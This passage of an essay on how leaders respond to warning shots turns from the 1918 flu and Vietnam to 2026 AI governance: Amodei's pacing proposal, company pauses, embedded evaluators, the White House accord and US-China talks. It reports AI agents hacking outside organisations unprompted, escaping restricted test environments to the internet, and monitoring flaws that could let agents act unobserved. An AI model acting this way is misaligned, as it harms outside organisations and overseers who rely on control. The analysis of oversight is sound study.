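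People forget even real disasters. The flu pandemic of 1918 killed tens of millions of people, but for decades it got far less attention than the First World War. After SARS, China's live animal markets stayed open, although even student textbooks warned that the disease might return. Sandberg also describes research finding that people who come through a hurricane unhurt tend to think the next one will be less likely and less severe. Many had been only at the edge of the storm but thought they had seen the worst of it. A government that gets through a mild pandemic could make the same mistake.

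Sandberg predicted that leaders would get little thanks for their response to COVID-19. The public would blame them for wrecking the economy whether or not keeping people apart worked. If it did work, people would conclude that the virus had never been so dangerous and that leaders had acted out of fear. This may help explain why American voters don't reward spending on preparedness.

He still thought a bad enough disaster could produce a lasting determination never to let it happen again. He pointed to the rules on medical experiments that followed the Second World War, and to the hotline and test ban that followed the Cuban missile crisis. To find out how common such successes are, researchers would have to list warnings before anyone knew what came of them, then check what leaders did about each one. MIRI's 2013 study moved in this direction by choosing cases for their resemblance to AI,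 though its authors already knew how most of them had ended.

### How leaders misuse history

Leaders argue from past cases too, and they often choose the wrong one. *Thinking in Time* (1986), by the political scientist Richard Neustadt and the historian Ernest May, describes a case from early 1976, when a soldier at Fort Dix in New Jersey died of a flu virus that seemed related to the one that caused the 1918 pandemic. Officials thought of that pandemic at once, and one cabinet secretary wrote that the new virus would kill a million Americans. The government vaccinated more than 40 million people that autumn. The epidemic never came, and the vaccine caused a form of paralysis in about one of every 100,000 people who received it.

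Preparing for a pandemic was reasonable, since the officials could not know that the virus would disappear. Their mistake was to treat making a vaccine and using it as a single decision. Russell Alexander, one of their advisers, had asked what evidence would make them store the vaccine and wait, but his colleagues did not pursue the question. Neustadt and May recommended asking questions like his routinely. They also told officials to write down what they knew, what was unclear and what they were presuming, and then to list both the differences and the similarities between past and present.

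Yuen Foong Khong studied the American decision to fight in Vietnam in *Analogies at War* (1992). President Johnson's advisers repeatedly compared Vietnam with Korea, where the United States had saved the South but provoked China into joining the war. George Ball, a senior diplomat, thought the French defeat in Vietnam in 1954 was a better guide, but the others replied that France had been a divided colonial power. Khong found such comparisons in private discussions too, which suggests that leaders don't use them only to sell decisions they have already made. He argued that the memory of Korea explains why Johnson chose to escalate gradually instead of bombing more heavily from the start. He concluded that leaders tend to pick cases that look similar on the surface and keep relying on them even when the evidence changes.

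The New York Fed made a similar mistake in 2008 when it took the rescue of LTCM as a model for Lehman Brothers. Many of the same firms met in the same building, but the potential rescuers were not financially healthy and the cost of a rescue was not fixed.

An analogy is sound only if the two cases share whatever produced the result. AI resembles nuclear weapons in some ways, such as the small number of leading rivals and the risk of a catastrophe that could reach the people in charge. But rival leaders have avoided nuclear war mainly because of deterrence, which works by making an attack suicidal. A nuclear weapon can deter an attack without being launched, whereas a company earns nothing from an AI system it keeps switched off. Restraint therefore costs an AI company money every day, as it cost a bank in 2005. If that difference matters most, the years before the financial crisis are a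 better guide to whether rival leaders will handle AI safely than the years since Hiroshima. Alexander's question is what evidence could change that judgement, and a good answer would be proof that companies can make most of the same money from systems they know how to control.

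## What AI company heads and governments have done so far

Shulman's 2013 argument was partly a forecast that visible signs of danger would appear, leaders would respond with safety measures, and those measures would be enough. The first part has come true. In the summer of 2026, during tests by OpenAI and Anthropic, the makers of ChatGPT and Claude, AI agents broke into the computer systems of outside organisations, though nobody had told them to.

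Most of the doubt was about the other two steps. With the earlier illustrative figures (90%, 80% and 80%), knowing that the first step held raises the chance that the whole argument holds from 58% to only 64%. Whether the second step has held depends on what counts as a safety measure. A speech takes no coordination, a pause by one company takes very little, and a bargain between rivals takes a lot.

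### Calls to slow down

On 12 September 2026, after a July letter titled "Pacing the Frontier", the head of Anthropic published an essay called *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He wrote, "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models." His reasons were that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, partly because AI systems now help to build their successors, and that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports his warning that within six to twelve months, more powerful agents could hijack large numbers of computers and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

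Amodei did not ask for a halt. He hoped that slowing down would buy an extra year or two for safety research before models reach critical levels of capability, and he proposed three steps:

1. Each leading company gives a team of outside evaluators roughly the access an employee has.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments seek a wider agreement that includes authoritarian ones.

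Anthropic committed to the first step whatever the others did. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that the industry needed to pace the frontier and promised to let in evaluators too. According to Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Elon Musk of xAI wrote "Dario is right", and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also expressed support. ETV Bharat reported that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, however, implied an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, and that Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety and security concerns.

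Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Musk later qualified his agreement, saying that research was unlikely to slow but that companies could keep new capabilities from the public. Withholding them would help against criminals who misuse released models. But it would do little about either of Amodei's two reasons for slowing down, because AI systems help to build their successors inside the companies, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face were in an internal test.

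Some people read the essay as marketing. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that Anthropic had filed confidential draft papers for a share sale, and that xAI had raised $20 billion to speed up its development. Warning that a product may get out of control is an unusual way to attract investors, though it also implies that the product is powerful. Even if the company heads are sincere, their statements will persuade rivals to hold back only if the race is a coordination game and somebody can verify the statements.

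### Pauses by one company at a time

In February Anthropic had moved in the other direction, dropping its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor and the newsletter Transformer reported that it would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. This condition is understandable, because a company that pauses alone may just hand the lead to a less careful one. But if every company adopted the same rule, none would pause in a close race, when they are most tempted to rush.

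Even so, both companies stopped some of their work later in the year.

| When | Company | What it held back | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| August | OpenAI | Some training of its latest models | Two weeks, longer for its largest planned run |
| August | Anthropic | Outside cybersecurity tests and riskier kinds of training | Several weeks |
| September | OpenAI | Training and internal use of its most capable models | 11 days |
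| October | OpenAI | The planned public release of GPT-6.1 Astra | No new date when the news came out |

The September pause followed another escape, in which a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. OpenAI then had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws, moved between systems and reached the live internet, as the company admitted in a statement quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI fixed what they found and resumed training on 1 October. It also said that the agents had found no easy way to reach the internet while hiding from its monitors.

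Two outside groups reviewed OpenAI's internal systems earlier in the year: METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models, and Redwood Research, which works on controlling them. They found several flaws, including one that could have let agents take hundreds of actions without being monitored. OpenAI said it had patched every flaw that affected its working safeguards, but the two groups had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

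Nobody forced OpenAI to pause training, and a company that cared only about winning the race would presumably have kept training while it made repairs. But the two pauses together lasted about 25 days, roughly a fifteenth of the shorter delay that Amodei wanted. They were also partly in OpenAI's own interest, because a company whose agents hack strangers can expect lawsuits and investigations. OpenAI has had to tell more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. Like fixing the millennium bug, and unlike joining a climate treaty, repairing the leaks gave much of the benefit to whoever did the work.

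### Evaluators inside the companies

Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. If a trusted outsider can confirm that Anthropic has kept its word, a rival has less reason to fear being the only one to hold back. The sooner the outsider would notice cheating, the less reason the rival has to worry. For example, if several companies agreed to stop training larger models and evaluators would detect a secret training run within a month, a company that cheated would gain about a month's head start before the others resumed, compared with perhaps a year without evaluators.

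On 15 October Anthropic said it had begun giving employee-like access to a team from METR, which will publish its assessments (Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026)). The team has six members. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude* reports that staff may share almost anything with them except users' data, legal matters and the design of the models, and that Anthropic can't forbid publication but can ask METR to redact information in categories fixed in advance.

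Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, had already answered that question with a flat no. METR has too few people and close social ties to the companies it examines, and Anthropic can take away whatever authority it grants. A bank can't throw out its supervisors. That objection is correct, and it means that METR can't stop Anthropic from doing anything. But METR could say publicly that it had lost its access, and rivals would then know that the bargain was off. Evaluators can be useful as an alarm even if they have no power to act as a brake. (Supervisors with real power can still be too slow, as Silicon Valley Bank showed.)

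Evaluators' financial ties to AI companies are a harder problem. Anthropic's other evaluators include the consultancy Accenture, which it pays directly and already runs a joint business group with. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that a group of evaluators had published an open letter against such arrangements. An evaluator that earns much more from selling a company's products than from inspecting them has an obvious reason to be lenient.

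OpenAI has done less than Altman promised. On 16 November it signed agreements with METR and three other groups. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks the four were good choices but the terms fall short of employee-level access. Each group has a defined project and sees what OpenAI thinks the project needs. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run so far of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by trial and reward. Apollo Research will have six people at OpenAI for four months. It may not publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, though it may say when OpenAI has refused.

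Outside evaluators also depend on employees feeling free to speak. OpenAI dismissed three people that autumn, saying they had violated its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed (CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026)). One of the two said that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. If so, the dismissals may have hindered the evaluators more than any contract clause.

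Above all, the evaluators have no agreed pace to check, because by early December the companies had announced no common limit on how fast to develop AI. They can report whether a company follows its own safety practices. Having evaluators before an agreement is probably better than the reverse, given how often disputes over inspection held up nuclear agreements, but the companies still have to reach the main agreement, on pace.

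### The White House accord

On 29 September six companies signed a one-page "White House Accord on Super Intelligence", the Trump administration's name for AI. Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs* lists the signatories as the heads of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic and xAI, with Greg Brockman signing for OpenAI. Each company promised four layers of control:

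- internal monitoring of its models, including whether they hack systems they should not touch;
- an internal team to check that the monitoring works;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator;
- a board committee to receive the reports and see that problems get fixed.

The accord is voluntary. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, it names no common auditor or standard testing method, so each company can choose its own. It also sets no limit on the pace of development, so Zuckerberg could sign it while seeing no need for an industry-wide slowdown. He called it "a significant positive step", according to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026).

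Its supporters can say that it brought in companies that had promised much less than Anthropic, and that it allows for later laws. Officials also followed up on 3 December, when they met the companies and set deadlines. Each company agreed to have an internal team and an outside auditor by 31 December 2026, and minimum standards for its controls by 31 January 2027. Each will also "aim" to have its board committee meet by 31 January (The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*).

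The accord may also have made it easier for companies to do less than they had promised. When OpenAI announced its four evaluators, it said it was carrying out the accord and did not mention Altman's stronger promise of 12 September, so Mowshowitz suspects that OpenAI is retreating from that promise. A standard that everyone can accept tends to be low, and a company that had promised more can then say it has complied.

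The government has shown little interest in going further. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes the accord as a turn away from a June order under which officials would examine advanced models before release, although that scheme was also voluntary. A new federal task force is due to report on AI's risks and opportunities around the start of February. The treaty studies in the previous section suggest that the lack of penalties is a bad sign, but they looked at governments, not companies.

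### Washington and Beijing

Alberto recounts that President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins", and that China's state newspaper *Global Times* called Amodei's plan an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and preserve an American monopoly. But two weeks after the essay appeared, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to set up a channel for warning each other of serious AI incidents and a regular dialogue, which was to meet by November (Berkowitz 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*).

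Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, said on 10 November that the United States and China also expected to exchange good methods for testing models before release and keeping humans in command of them. He said the aim was to guard against shared risks and prevent misunderstandings, and warned against illusions about how much the two countries' interests overlap (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)).

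Six days later the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers, and Beijing protested. When the two presidents met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi called for closer coordination against AI's safety risks and for keeping AI under human control (Global Times, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations*, 2026). Trump told the wider summit that the United States opposed global regulation of AI (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). The two countries would cooperate more on AI, according to China's account of the talks, but neither side announced a major breakthrough (The Straits Times, *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*).

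The side that is behind in a race loses little by calling for joint safety rules, so Xi's words don't prove that China would agree to a slowdown if Trump did. Gromyko likewise lost little in 1946 by proposing to destroy bombs that only the Americans had. The alert channel is more substantial. It could stop one government from mistaking a runaway AI system for an attack by the other, and, as with the hotline of 1963, neither side gives up any advantage by using it. The hotline came before the arms treaties, though SALT I took another nine years. A modest start can therefore lead to larger agreements, but it doesn't guarantee them.

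### Did the incidents work as warning shots?

Soares expected warning shots to change little, while MacAskill expected signs of danger to prompt action. Events after July can be read as supporting both views.

The speed of the response supports MacAskill's view. The United States and China agreed on their alert channel about ten weeks after the attack on Hugging Face, and Anthropic had METR inside the company after about three months. Amodei said the attack was one of the two things that changed his mind. The accord's line about hacking suggests that the incidents also influenced Trump's advisers. Some of this response might have happened without the incidents.

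In Soares's favour, none of the new American measures is compulsory, and the incidents did not persuade Trump that the industry needs binding rules. The response has also largely addressed the kind of accident that had just happened. OpenAI closed its leaks and improved its monitoring, which will help against the next escape but not necessarily against a model that behaves well until it is too capable to stop. South Korea was much better prepared for COVID-19 after its MERS outbreak, but the two diseases are similar.

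Five months is too short a time to judge Soares's prediction, given how slowly financial reform came after 1907 and how soon it weakened after 2008. A fairer test will be what the companies and governments do after an uneventful year.

### "An easy coordination problem?"

Several months before the attack on Hugging Face, Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts questioned whether coordinating to stop an AI race should be hard for the heads of AI companies. In *An easy coordination problem?* (Grace, 2026), she accepted that an ordinary person would struggle to stop one. But she noted that Altman, Musk, Hassabis and Amodei all say AI poses a huge and imminent risk, and all continue to race. She asked whether a mutual pause would really fail to happen if these four talked and decided they wanted one. She thought they could probably win over the other people they needed and work out how to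 verify and enforce the pause.

She granted that one of those people is the leader of China, but asked what problem that posed. She asked whether any of the others could contact him, whether he would respond to reason or incentives, and whether they had anything he wanted. She pointed out that these people are extremely rich, powerful and clever, and that one of them is a world team champion at Diplomacy, a board game about making alliances. She didn't feel that they were really trying.

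This argument is more a challenge than a proof, but it is a good one, because "arms race" doesn't explain a failure to coordinate unless someone identifies which step fails. It is also right that the small number of people helps, since four people who know each other can coordinate far more easily than the 66 delegations in London in 1933 could. By mid-September all four had publicly supported pacing, which is close enough to a pause to make her question more pressing, but they have still not announced a joint limit. Some of the obstacles people usually name explain much more than others.

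**Rivalry between states** limits how long a pause by American companies could last, but doesn't rule one out. If Chinese companies were nine months behind and kept advancing at the same speed, a six-month American pause would leave a three-month lead. Alberto thinks China is far enough behind to allow a slowdown. Amodei wants to protect that lead by restricting sales of advanced chips to China and preventing the theft of models. These measures make his second step safer but his third harder, because China would be agreeing to a slowdown that keeps it behind, and the dispute over chips in November shows that it objects to being kept behind.

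**Verification** is probably easier among American companies than Grace's critics assume, because evaluators are already inside two of them and training the largest models takes so much equipment that it is hard to hide. It is much harder across borders. American satellites could count Soviet missile silos, but they can't show whether a data centre is training a new model or answering customers' questions. Outside evaluators could also miss things, since OpenAI's own monitors could have missed hundreds of actions by its agents.

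Profit gives an AI company a strong reason not to pause alone, but only a weak reason to refuse a joint pause. If every company stopped at once, each could keep selling its existing models and would save the cost of training new ones. Investors who had paid for rapid growth would be unhappy, but no company would lose customers to a rival with newer models. Such agreements raise competition-law concerns for the same reason, since firms that jointly promise not to improve their products resemble a cartel. Amodei acknowledges that some useful forms of coordination are legally difficult and need government support.

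**Disagreement about the danger** is a more serious obstacle. Grace chose four people because they say the risk is huge, but a pause would also require the cooperation of people who don't say so, such as Zuckerberg. Even the four may agree less than it seems. Suppose two company heads both put the risk of catastrophe at 10%, but one thinks a year's pause would cut it to 5% and the other only to 9.5%. If each values his own life at $1 billion, the pause is worth $50 million to the first and $5 million to the second. Both can sincerely warn the public about the risk, yet both may be unwilling to give up a fortune for a pause.

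Nobody can say where the threshold lies, so each month of progress looks harmless by itself, and Barrett's theory predicts that even frightened companies will cheat. This is a bigger problem for pacing than for a full pause, because a pause would set a clear line in place of the unknown threshold. Everyone can tell whether a company has stopped training larger models, but companies could keep arguing about whether it has slowed down enough.

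Grace's account leaves out the American president, who could protect the companies from competition law, put pressure on those that refuse to join, and bargain with Xi. He has said no. That makes the problem harder than she suggests, although solving it still means persuading only a handful of people. Her argument works well against the claim that coordination is impossible, but it gives much less support to relying on elites, because if a pause really would be easy, the people who could arrange it have so far chosen not to.

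### Whether the measures could be enough

In November Amodei published a second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which proposes principles for legislation and describes what Anthropic has done voluntarily towards them. He argues that the size of the risk depends heavily on the choices of AI's builders and the societies that govern it, and that the right choices can make it very small. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz replies that Amodei has to believe this, because nothing else would justify Anthropic's strategy of competing at the frontier while setting an example to others. Mowshowitz agrees that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, but considers even Anthropic's standards badly inadequate for future ones.

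Christiano and Dai had this disagreement in 2013, and it now applies to real systems. If each generation of AI is only slightly harder to control than the last, evaluators, audits and pauses of a few weeks give companies a chance to learn from mistakes like those of last summer. If control fails suddenly above some level of capability, these measures will only have improved the safety of systems that would not have killed anyone anyway. The record so far can't settle which is true, because in both cases we would expect the safeguards on present systems to be repairable.

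AI companies are still finding basic faults. OpenAI, for example, ran its most advanced models in environments that its own agents later found several ways to escape, and it discovered this only because it had paused to check.
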